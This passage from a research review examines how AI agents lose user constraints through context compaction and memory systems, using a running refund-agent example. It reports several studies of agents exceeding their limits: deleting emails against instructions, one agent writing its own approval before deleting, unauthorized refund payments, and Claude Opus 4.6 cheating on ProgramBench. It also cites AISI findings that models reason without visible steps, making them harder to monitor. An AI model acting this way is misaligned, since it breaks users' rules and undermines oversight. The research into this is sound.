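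The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of these, the summary described the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary lacked the instruction and 8% of those where the summary included it. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries. Wang and colleagues continued from each summary five times, with a different wording of "Keep going" each time.

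Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. So an agent may break a rule that has just been repeated to it. A human taking over the work would probably obey the rule once they knew about it.

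### Planting a rule and looking for it in the summary

To measure the loss more systematically, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called CONPACT, which some later work cites under its earlier name, COMPINT. The tests cover what they call side constraints, which are instructions from a user that govern how a task is done and stay in force as the work goes on. A side constraint limits how the agent can pursue the task's goal but doesn't change the goal. The manager's 200-dollar rule, for example, is a side constraint on handling refunds.

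Each test has four steps.

1. Take a history of about 100,000 tokens. Some histories show agents using tools, some show an agent doing research online, and some are conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. Add one of 15 handwritten constraints to the user's first message, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them.
3. Shorten the history with one of several compaction methods.
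4. Ask another model, GPT-5.4, whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the result as an instruction.

There were 50 histories of each kind, giving 750 tests for each method and kind of history. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model that wrote summaries, was given longer histories (220,000 tokens) and fewer tests because of the cost. The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived.

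| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions with a section for constraints | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general instructions | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, instructions with a section for constraints | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general instructions | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
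| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general instructions | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deleting less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that agents kept an average of 17% of the constraints, which matches a plain average of all the figures in the table. That average includes two methods that write no summary and could hardly have kept a constraint from the first message. It also combines very different models: GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints on average, while the open models kept about 9%. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular agent will lose.

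The judge seems reliable. A person labeled 50 of the shortened histories without seeing the judge's verdicts, and every label matched. A second model's verdicts matched the judge's in 98.5% of about 2,000 cases.

The weak results on chats may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues made those histories. Each one joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with the constraint in the first. An agent that writes one program has a more coherent history. The refund agent deals with hundreds of customers whose claims are mostly unrelated, so its history may resemble the chats more than the research runs, where GPT-5.4-mini kept 98%.

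### What helps a rule survive

Summaries kept a much larger share of the constraints when histories were short, up to about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries grew only slightly as the histories got longer. With general instructions, those by gpt-oss-120b averaged 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000. The lower bound on summary length, described earlier, doesn't explain the loss of a single rule, because one rule fits easily into 857 tokens.

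Summaries were also more likely to keep constraints that appeared later. When gpt-oss-120b's summary had a section for constraints, the model kept 36% of those at the start of a tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because later constraints are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. The refund manager gave the 200-dollar rule in the first week, and early constraints were the ones the model left out most often.

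Users can make a rule slightly more likely to be kept by changing how they phrase it. With the same model and instructions, calling a rule "an important constraint" raised the share of rules kept from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule at different points in a chat also helped, but going beyond about 30 repetitions added little.

Changing what the model is asked to write down makes more difference. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general instructions telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. On the chats, this raised the share of constraints kept from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. Both models still lost most of the constraints.

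The handwritten constraints, such as giving measurements in metric units, were unrelated to the surrounding work, so a model might reasonably treat them as unimportant. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 constraints from people's real requests for software changes, along with the histories of the agents that worked on those requests. One user wanted the agent to ignore certain error messages. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked.

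### Acting on a summary without the rule

Wang and colleagues also tested what agents do after a constraint disappears. In one experiment, they chose six constraints whose effects are easy to see in an agent's behavior and gave the agent a request that tested each one. For instance, a user who had forbidden the agent to send emails asked it to email Sarah that the user would be late. The correct response was to write a draft.

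| What the agent had | Share of responses that obeyed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history, constraint never given | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

With the summary alone, the agent obeyed little more often than if the user had never given the constraint. With the full history, it obeyed much more often but still disobeyed about a quarter of the time, probably because the constraint was so far back. It obeyed most often with a short summary that had the constraint at the end. These figures leave out responses that the judge couldn't classify, but the gap between the last two rows is far too large for those responses to explain.

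### Task scores that hardly change

Agents nevertheless complete long jobs after many compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* describes tests with larger models, all of them older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. All four worked in the same agent program, OpenCode, on three benchmarks:

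- **PaperBench:** write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper.
- **ProgramBench:** rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read.
- **PostTrainBench:** improve a small language model within ten hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers first varied how long the history could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed across the range. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Gemini's history grew so slowly that it rarely needed compaction, so its results are little evidence of compaction's effect. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect.

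They then compared five compaction methods at 160,000 tokens. None clearly beat the simplest, in which the agent's own model writes the summary. The table shows the results on PaperBench.

| Method | Result on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | 0.59 for GPT-5.4, 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| The program also deletes old tool results | Close to the first method |
| The program also saves the full history to a file | Close to the first method for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
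| The program removes the agent's older reasoning before the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, no drop for the other two |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4, 0.18 for GPT-5.3-Codex, no clear change for Opus 4.6 |

Each PaperBench result comes from three papers with two runs each, so only the larger differences mean much. One of these is the drop for GPT-5.4 when it lost its older reasoning, which suggests that an agent's reasons for earlier decisions can be worth keeping even when the code it wrote is still there.

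### The rules that disappeared in the same runs

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its work, must not use the internet, and must write its own program that doesn't depend on the original. These rules appear once, in the user's first message, so after a compaction the agent can see them only if the summary repeats them.

On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the agent was explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist.

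On average, a summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the rules, one by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. This difference between models probably explains part of the rise over a run, because the GPT models compacted far more often and so wrote most of the later summaries. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the summaries, was a little too lenient. When one of the researchers labeled 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements were over rules that Sonnet had counted as present.

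### Why agents can finish the job without the rules

The scores held steady even though the summaries left out rules, because the agent's progress is also recorded in files. An agent that is rebuilding a program saves its code to disk as it works. After a compaction, it can open the files, see which parts exist and run the tests again. If the summary describes the progress badly, the agent can correct it from the files. But the rule against using the internet was only in the conversation, so the agent loses it after a compaction if the summary leaves it out.

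The benchmark scores mostly measure the finished product, so they can stay high even when the agent's summaries leave out the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* takes its title from this. The goal of each of its tasks stays fixed, with no user to change it, and much of the agent's own work is saved on disk.

The researchers tested this explanation on 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people had given instructions as the work went on. A model extracted 269 constraints still in force just before a compaction, and another step checked whether each one survived in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

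The overall 81% is not directly comparable with CONPACT's much worse results, because the two tests counted different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints described features to build, which the agent needs in its summary anyway to continue the task. The SWE-chat judge also counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, whereas the CONPACT judge looked for a stated instruction. A second judge put the SWE-chat losses at 24.5% instead of 19%, but instructions about what to build still survived best.

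The refund agent would probably show the same pattern. It can check the sales system again to see which orders customers have paid for and which refunds have gone out, but the manager's limit might exist only in an old message.

### Why saving the full history did not help

In one of the five methods, the program saved the whole conversation to disk before each compaction, which should preserve rules that exist only in the conversation. The summary included the file's location so the agent could find it. As the table above shows, scores on PaperBench stayed about the same for two models and fell for the third.

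This result is limited evidence about the value of such a file. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were already doing about as well with frequent compaction as with little, so the file had little to improve. The comparison also used task scores, which can stay the same whether or not an agent recovers a forgotten rule. And an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it.

An employee taking over a job is in a better position because they expect there to be rules and can ask about them. They can search the saved file for information that would otherwise be permanently lost.

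### How often a missing rule leads to a violation

A lost rule does harm only if the agent later does what it forbade. This happened often in the inbox experiment, because the job involved deleting emails and the agent had a delete tool. It was much rarer on ProgramBench, where agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases when the summary lacked it and 0.3% when the summary contained it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 missing constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

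Some agents also cheated before they had forgotten anything. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it first did so before any compaction.

Leaving a rule out of a summary seems riskier the more directly the agent's next step involves that rule. Refunds are a bad case because each large claim is a request for the kind of payment that the manager's rule restricts. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the limits out of the summary in a simulated refund task. Agents made unauthorized payments in 12 of 25 runs, compared with none when they could still see the limits.

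### Losing track of what is already done

An agent that can look up every fact again may still not know where it is in the task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can repeat any query. They used the model MiniMax-M3 and forced compaction at very small sizes (2,000 to 16,000 tokens).

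Researchers stopped an agent at 590 points where compaction was due, meaning its history would be replaced by a summary. They restored the apps to the same state each time and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the full recent history or only the new summary and the last exchange. With the summary, its first action ended in an error about 11 percentage points more often than with the full history. From the second action on, it also repeated earlier queries noticeably more often. The agent seemed to make mistakes first and then look up information it had already had.

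The agent also had trouble recognizing that it was finished. Min and colleagues went back to the last decision before the end of a task and asked the agent for its next action ten times under each of three conditions. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 45% of cases with the summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with only the most recent messages. The summary's list of completed and planned steps apparently made the task look unfinished.

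In the same simulated apps, keeping recent messages and deleting older ones worked as well as summaries, or slightly better, at limits between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. But on a separate set of AppWorld tasks with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, agents solved 71% of the tasks with summaries and 64% with only recent messages, compared with 86% with the full history.

Better instructions for writing the summary narrowed this gap. Min and colleagues had a model compare better and worse summaries from 12 points in earlier runs and then rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, MiniMax-M3 solved 77% of the tasks. The same instructions raised another model's success rate, that of Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 46% to 84%, slightly above its result with the full history. The experiments used one benchmark and context limits hundreds of times smaller than current context windows, so the size of the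 effect in an ordinary agent is unknown.

An employee could make the same kind of mistake with a summary that contains the line "Order 4471: refund approved, send payment". The agent may have sent the payment just before it stopped, so the employee should check the payment records first to avoid paying the customer twice.

### Keeping rules in a separate list

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the rules separate from the summary. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even if the user had moved on to an unrelated question. It adds a one-sentence version of any such instruction to a list. The program keeps this list outside the history and attaches it to the end of every summary, so compaction never changes it.

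The list contained 90.3% of the planted constraints in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-use histories and 95.1% in the research runs. Agents that had both the summary and the list chose the response that obeyed the constraint at least 93% of the time. Agents that had only the summary did so about 54% of the time, which is close to guessing because each question offered two answers. The extra work took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens, and neither the agent nor the summarizing model needed retraining.

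This is one of the most useful results in the section for a successor, because a list of standing rules in short sentences is easy to read, and the small model also saves a few of the user's own words as evidence for each rule. But the figures count only the planted rules that reached the list, not any passing remarks the small model also recorded as rules, which a person would have to sort out. The procedure adds new rules and skips duplicates, so if the manager later raised the limit to 300 dollars, the list might contain both amounts.

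The small model also extracts rules only from what the user wrote. The promise to call Mrs Dunne and the reason for refusing Mr Harkin both came from the agent, so the list would include neither.

### Checking each entry against its source

Summaries can also fail by adding things. Min and Chen found many to-dos without a source. Only a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but the model wrote about four new ones each time, so deleting them once wouldn't be enough.

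Their remedy works on every summary before the agent sees it.

1. The program splits the summary into its separate entries.
2. For each entry, it looks up related passages in the tool results.
3. A judge model estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary.
4. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they were.

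In one AppWorld task, the user wanted today's habit log to be a copy of the previous day's, except that they hadn't meditated today. The log answers each habit with yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to "no". The agent's summary recorded the request as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It failed in two of three runs. When the program removed that entry from the summary, the agent went back to the user's words and succeeded in all three.

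Min and Chen tested the method with two models on two benchmarks. The share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The judge cost less than 0.2 cents per task. Asking the model that wrote the summary to judge its own entries worked less well. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, it left the agent less reliable than no check at all.

The check tests whether an entry has a source, but that was almost unrelated to whether the entry was correct. About 92% of the entries with a source were right, compared with 91% of those without one. The method may help mainly because it removes many open to-dos, where an error is especially likely to become an action. It kept only between 28% and 65% of them, compared with more than 90% of the exact identifiers.

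That is a problem for someone taking over. In these tests, the user's instructions always stayed in view, so the agent could do without a to-do that repeated them. The employee may have only the summary. Suppose the agent promised the Friday call in an email, and the email tool returned only "sent". The judge might then find no source for the entry "Call Mrs Dunne on Friday", and the program would delete the line the employee is relying on. Marking such entries as unconfirmed and leaving them in would be safer for a human reader. Min and Chen haven't tested the method on conversations with several user messages, where they say the earlier messages would also have to count as sources.

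### What this means for the refund agent's last summary

The employee probably needs to worry least about the order number. Summaries tend to reproduce identifiers accurately, and the sales system can confirm that order 4471 exists and whether a refund has gone out. The manager's rule is much more likely to be left out, because it came early, it limits how the agent may work, and three weeks of separate claims followed it. Of the protections described here, a separate list of rules would help most, provided the manager gave the rule in a message to the agent.

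If no one set up such a list, the employee can search the log for the rules. Wang and colleagues found their 126 real constraints by searching for phrases such as "do not", "never" and "only if", then having models examine the 1,610 paragraphs that came up. At that rate, the employee would read about 13 paragraphs for each genuine rule. The search would also miss rules that contain none of those phrases, such as "No refund above 200 dollars without my approval", so it would help to add words from the business, such as "approval" and "refund".

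The agent's reason for refusing Mr Harkin may not be recorded anywhere a search could find it. A summary can be checked only against what the agent wrote down or received, and models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the models tested before it, the limit was about six minutes. Comparing a photograph of a lamp with a product listing takes a person far less time than that. If the refund agent made the comparison without writing anything down, the log contains the photograph and the refusal but not the reason, and the employee will have to repeat the comparison.

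## Tests of errors in long-term memory entries

A mistake in a memory entry can persist for months, whereas a summary lasts only until the next compaction. The refund agent may have built up thousands of entries like "Mrs Dunne: call on Friday". People can read all of them, but they may not be faithful or sufficient. Researchers measure the errors and gaps by giving a memory system conversations whose facts they already know.

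### How one update can erase a true entry

A memory system typically builds its store in three steps.

1. After a conversation, a language model extracts the facts worth keeping and writes each one as a short entry.
2. The system searches the store for existing entries on the same subject.
3. A model compares the new entry with the old ones, then adds it, changes or deletes an old entry, or does nothing.

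Suppose the store contains the entry "Refunds above 200 dollars need the manager's approval". In the third week, the manager writes, "For the recalled kettles, go up to 500 without asking me." The model extracts "Refunds up to 500 dollars need no approval", omitting that this applies only to the recalled kettles. The system then detects a conflict with the old entry and keeps the newer one. If it saves neither the earlier version nor the manager's message, nothing in the store shows that the rule was ever different, and the employee follows the new one.

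Some systems skip the comparison and only add entries. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this because contradictions pile up and the agent may retrieve either version. But a visible contradiction can be better than an overwrite for an employee who takes over from the agent, because someone who finds both 200 and 500 dollars will know to ask the manager.

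### Scoring each step separately

Most tests of memory systems check only the final answer to a question. In simplified notation, that answer depends on four operations:

memory = update(extract(conversations))

answer = model(question, retrieve(memory, question))

A wrong answer could come from an error in extraction, updating or answering. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark, first released in 2025, that scores each stage separately.

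The researchers invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over 10 to 20 years, and generated about 1,500 rounds of conversation between each user and an assistant. They annotated 14,948 memory points (single facts about a user), of which 3,122 are updates, and wrote 3,467 questions. The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. Eight people checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the annotations in them correct.

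The table shows the results for six memory systems, in percent. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also stores relations between entries.

| System | Facts stored | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
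| MemOS | 74.1 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

Zep has no extraction scores because Chen and colleagues found no way to list all the entries it had made from a given session. Six of the nine researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system that did best on most measures.

### Missing, invented and outdated entries

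Omission was the most common failure. Four of the five systems with extraction scores stored fewer than half of the facts. They did better on important facts. When Chen and colleagues weighted the facts by importance and gave half credit for partial entries, Mem0's score rose from 43% to 65%.

Invented entries were also common. On a scale where a fully correct entry scores 1 and a partly correct one 0.5, the average was between 0.32 and 0.62. Entries that matched an annotated fact were mostly right, so most of the errors were in the other material the systems stored. In one example, the assistant mentions the user's friends "Linda and Mark", the user replies with "Linda and Joseph", and the system stores Mark.

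Systems that stored more facts also tended to store more distractors. MemOS stored the most facts but ignored only 45% of the distractors. Memobase ignored 81%, but it stored few facts of any kind, and a system that stored nothing would ignore every distractor.

Most of the update errors were omissions. If Mrs Dunne moves her call to Monday, the store will probably still list it for Friday or not list it at all. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to missing entries, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. The researchers may also have missed some new facts that were in the store, because they checked only the ten entries that each system retrieved for an update.

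The systems made an incorrect change in at most 1.2% of the required updates. Chen and colleagues warn that this low figure isn't reassuring, because the systems made so few updates. Of the updates they did make, between 0.7% (MemOS) and 10% (Memobase) were wrong. These scores cover only facts that really changed, so they don't measure how often a system overwrites an entry that is still true, as in the kettle example.

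Chen and colleagues also made a longer version of the benchmark by adding unrelated questions and math problems until each user's history reached about a million tokens. Mem0 stored 3% of the facts in this version, down from 43%. MemOS stored 82%, more than before, but ignored only 29% of the distractors. Most messages in the refund agent's history are likewise unrelated to any particular customer.

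Neither version tests whether a fact survives for long. *Route to Remember* (2026) points out that the benchmark includes each question only in the session that first makes it answerable. It adds a test that repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later, which is closer to what a successor needs after three weeks of refunds.

### Later results on the same benchmark

Newer systems store far more of the facts. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose whether to store each new piece of information, hold it until more details arrive, search older entries first, or ignore it. The best version stored 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. However, it ignored only 19.2% of the distractors, so about four in five of the assistant's false statements got into the store. The paper's table marks lower figures as better on this measure, but under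 the benchmark's definition higher is better.

MemReader also answered only 57% of the questions correctly, fewer than MemOS, although a different model wrote the answers. Poor retrieval may be one reason. *SAGE* (2026), which describes another memory system, reports an audit of 763 questions from the benchmark. The store held every memory needed to answer them, but the ten retrieved entries included at least one of those memories for only 21.8% of the questions. *MemAudit* (2026) likewise found that a store often held evidence that its normal search could not retrieve. The employee may still find such entries by exporting the whole store and searching it by name or order number.

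Zhao and colleagues report more balanced results for their system, MOSAIC. It stored 83.9% of the facts, ignored 69.7% of the distractors and answered 73.1% of the questions correctly. It was still weak at updating, with 55.8% of updates correct, 41.4% missed and 2.9% wrong. Its share of wrong updates was higher than that of any of the original six systems. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports a similar result for its system, which uses a model to check every change to the store. That system made 46.8% of updates correctly and missed 48.6%.

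MOSAIC compares each new fact with the most similar entries and asks a language model whether they conflict. If there is a conflict, MOSAIC updates the old entry, rejects the new one, or flags both for a person to review. Zhao and colleagues tested this step by planting 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure, such as a target of 160/100 instead of 130/80. MOSAIC caught 33 of them, while six other systems caught between one and seven. However, MOSAIC ran on a different language model from the others, and the score counted only errors caught, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored 100%. Flagging is still the safest of the three options for a successor, because the successor can see both the 200-dollar rule and the kettle message.

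### Entries that go beyond their sources

An entry can also be wrong even when every fact behind it is true. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an office assistant. One email says that employee A will receive £15,000 in severance pay, and another that employee B will receive £25,000. The memory system merges them into "Severance payments of £15K–£25K for European staff". When employee C asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, although no email mentions employee C or that amount.

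Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured how often entries claim more than their sources support. They took 400 unedited entries written by two memory systems. Each entry cited earlier passages of conversation. They split each entry into the separate claims that must all be true for the entry to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the new job, and the job being the reason for the move. Two models judged each claim, and a further review settled their disagreements.

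Many entries looked unsupported only because their citations were incomplete. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 more passages from the earlier history, they found support for nearly 60% of the entries that had looked unsupported, but between 17% and 21% of all entries remained unsupported. An employee who finds no support in an entry's cited passages should therefore search the rest of the history before rejecting the entry. This is possible only if someone has kept the history.

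Automatic checkers that screened entries before they were stored still accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. Asking a checker to verify more details could also make it reject more of the valid entries, even when all the added details were true.

### Keeping the original record beside the summary

Many memory systems keep only the extracted entries, which are short and easy to search. Du argues that any agent that runs for more than a few sessions should also keep its full raw records. Storage is rarely a problem, since the 160,000 tokens of conversation with each HaluMem user would fit into about a megabyte of plain text. Connecting a short entry to the right passage in a long history is harder.

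In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a design called SoMem, which stores two kinds of document. Source records hold the original interactions, and the agent can't change them. Topic documents are ordinary text files in which the agent groups what it has learned under headings and revises it over time. Footnotes give the date of each statement and link it to its source records.

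In the refund agent's memory, a topic document on customers might contain the line "Mrs Dunne expects a call on Friday", with a link to her email. When the agent edits a document, the program checks that the source records are unchanged and that every link leads to a real record. If either check fails, the program discards the edit. It doesn't check whether the linked record supports the statement, so the agent could still turn the kettle exception into a general rule, but the employee could follow the link and read the manager's words. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a meeting moves to a new venue, and the revised paragraph links to both the original plan and the change.

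The memory system SoMem correctly answered 89.0% of 1,540 questions about long conversations when the model GPT-6 Luna wrote the memory and answered from it. The best competing memory system reached 86.3%, and GPT-6 Luna reached 84.2% with the full conversations in its input. SoMem also led on two other benchmarks, by 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues then took parts of the finished memory away from the model that answered the questions.

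| What the model could read | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Topic documents and source records | 89.0 |
| Source records only | 86.0 |
| Topic documents only | 80.3 |

The original records alone were more useful than the agent's organized notes alone. Without the originals, the score for questions about a single fact fell from 94.5% to 83.4%, and for questions about time from 88.2% to 78.5%. The score for questions that combine several facts hardly fell. The notes tended to lose details like the day of Mrs Dunne's call. Fu and colleagues didn't rebuild the memory for these tests, so an agent told from the start that it would lose the originals might have written fuller notes.

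### Whether other models could use the memory

Fu and colleagues had three models each write a memory of the same conversations, then had four models answer questions using each memory. All 12 combinations scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. Models did not score consistently lower when using a memory written by a different model. The highest score came from Qwen 3.8 Flash using a memory written by GPT-5.6 Luna.

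This is encouraging for a successor, because the notes don't depend on the habits of the model that wrote them. But all the readers were models with search tools, and they answered questions instead of continuing a task. The grading was also lenient, since the judge model was instructed to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the reference answer. On a benchmark with longer histories, SoMem's pass rate was 69% with one judge model and 84% with another, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of judge.

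### The case for ordinary documents and what they cost

A person taking over can open ordinary documents in any text editor and read them without the encoder or the agent's own model. Headings group related facts, so the employee could read everything about Mrs Dunne in one place, whereas a vector database returns separate fragments. People can also correct a document directly.

The main cost is the computing needed to write and read them. On the 1,540 questions, Fu and colleagues put SoMem's total cost at $229.73, compared with $6.75 for Mem0, which answered 80.3% correctly. SoMem also scored 80.3% without its source records, so in that condition it had no advantage over Mem0 on this benchmark despite the extra cost. Discounts for repeated input would reduce SoMem's total to about $96.

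Writing the memory of ten long conversations cost 118.85 dollars, about half of the undiscounted total. That is roughly 12 dollars per conversation, paid once. Each question then cost about 7 cents and, with the two models that Fu and colleagues timed, took around 20 seconds, because the model searches and reads several times before it answers. An agent that consulted its memory 10,000 times would spend about 700 dollars on reading alone, an expense that a human reader avoids.

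Keeping the originals also creates legal and practical problems. The originals contain everything customers wrote, including details a summary would have left out. An archive that no one can change also conflicts with a customer's request to delete personal data. Fu and colleagues say that real use would require access controls and rules on how long to keep records.

### Which entries the agent used for a decision

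Even if the employee can read every entry, they may not know which ones influenced a decision. Suppose the agent paid a 400-dollar refund on a sofa without asking anyone, and its memory contains both the 200-dollar rule and the exception for kettles. The agent may have retrieved only the exception, retrieved both and misapplied them, or retrieved neither. Its memory may also have changed since then. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that if a system doesn't record where its entries came from and how it used them, an auditor can inspect only their current contents.

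*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, lists what a record of each retrieval should contain. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, add requirements from a working recorder. Together, they suggest that the refund agent's log would need:

- the search query or event that triggered the retrieval, and when it happened
- each entry that came back, in the version and exact wording that reached the model, including any cut
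- the original source of each entry and whether it was still valid
- everything else in the model's input at that moment
- the model's reply and all its later actions

Xu and colleagues record the requests on their way to the model, because an agent program can insert memories into a request without saving them in its own history. They also need the rest of the input to tell whether a memory added anything. If the manager's rule was already in the current conversation, a correct decision doesn't show that the agent used the memory.

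They applied this method to 8,000 runs in which agents with one of three memory systems fixed real software bugs. A judge model read the records and decided whether each entry was relevant and whether the agent had acted on it. An entry generally counted as acted on only if the agent used a specific detail from it and had no other source for that detail.

On average, 72% to 99% of the entries in a retrieval were irrelevant, depending on the system. The agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. Across all the runs, they acted on only 714 entries, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference. The judge couldn't determine the effect of the other 213, even with complete records and the correct solution to each bug. A log showing the 200-dollar rule in the agent's input therefore proves only that the agent could have used it.

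As with latent memory, running the same request again without the memory gives stronger evidence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute a harmful reply to memory only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved. The employee could test the sofa refund by removing only the kettle exception from the recorded input and running the request again. Each version would need more than one run, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

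A long log of retrievals and results can't replace such tests, as Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*. The problem arises when an agent retrieves the same number of entries every time, which is the usual practice. In the simplest version of the argument, the chance of success is a baseline plus a contribution from each retrieved entry:

success = baseline + value of entry 1 + … + value of entry k

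Suppose an agent always retrieves two entries and succeeds 80% of the time. Its success rate without any entries could be 80%, with the entries contributing nothing, or 20%, with each entry adding 30 percentage points. The log fits both explanations, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. In this simple case, we can still use the log to tell whether one entry contributes more than another, but not whether either contributes anything.

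Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found that none of them determined the value of a single entry. The remedy is to vary how many entries the agent retrieves, draw them from one shared store, and sometimes include relevant entries that it has rarely retrieved. On one benchmark, this raised the share of entries with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that benchmark and rose by 2.7 points on another. These values are averages over many tasks, so the employee could learn from them that the 200-dollar entry usually helps, but not why the agent paid for the sofa.

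## Experiments in which a successor takes over unfinished work

The most direct test of whether a record is sufficient is to stop an agent partway, give its work and the record to a successor, and see how well the successor continues. Two experiments from 2026 do this with language models as successors. The studies with people are smaller, and their participants read or check an agent's work but don't finish it.

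### Interrupting a coding agent at 181 points

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. They chose tasks rated as taking between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B worked on each one, and the researchers froze its files at up to three moments:

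- after its first change to the program's code (75 points)
- after the first test or similar check that followed a change (75 points)
- after the first change it made once a check had failed (31 points, because many runs never got that far)

A new agent then continued from the frozen files. It always received the original description of the problem, along with one of four kinds of handover:

- **Files only:** no account of what the first agent had done.
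- **Raw log:** everything the first agent had done and seen up to that point.
- **Free summary:** an account in ordinary prose that a model wrote from the log.
- **Structured note:** a short record with fixed fields.

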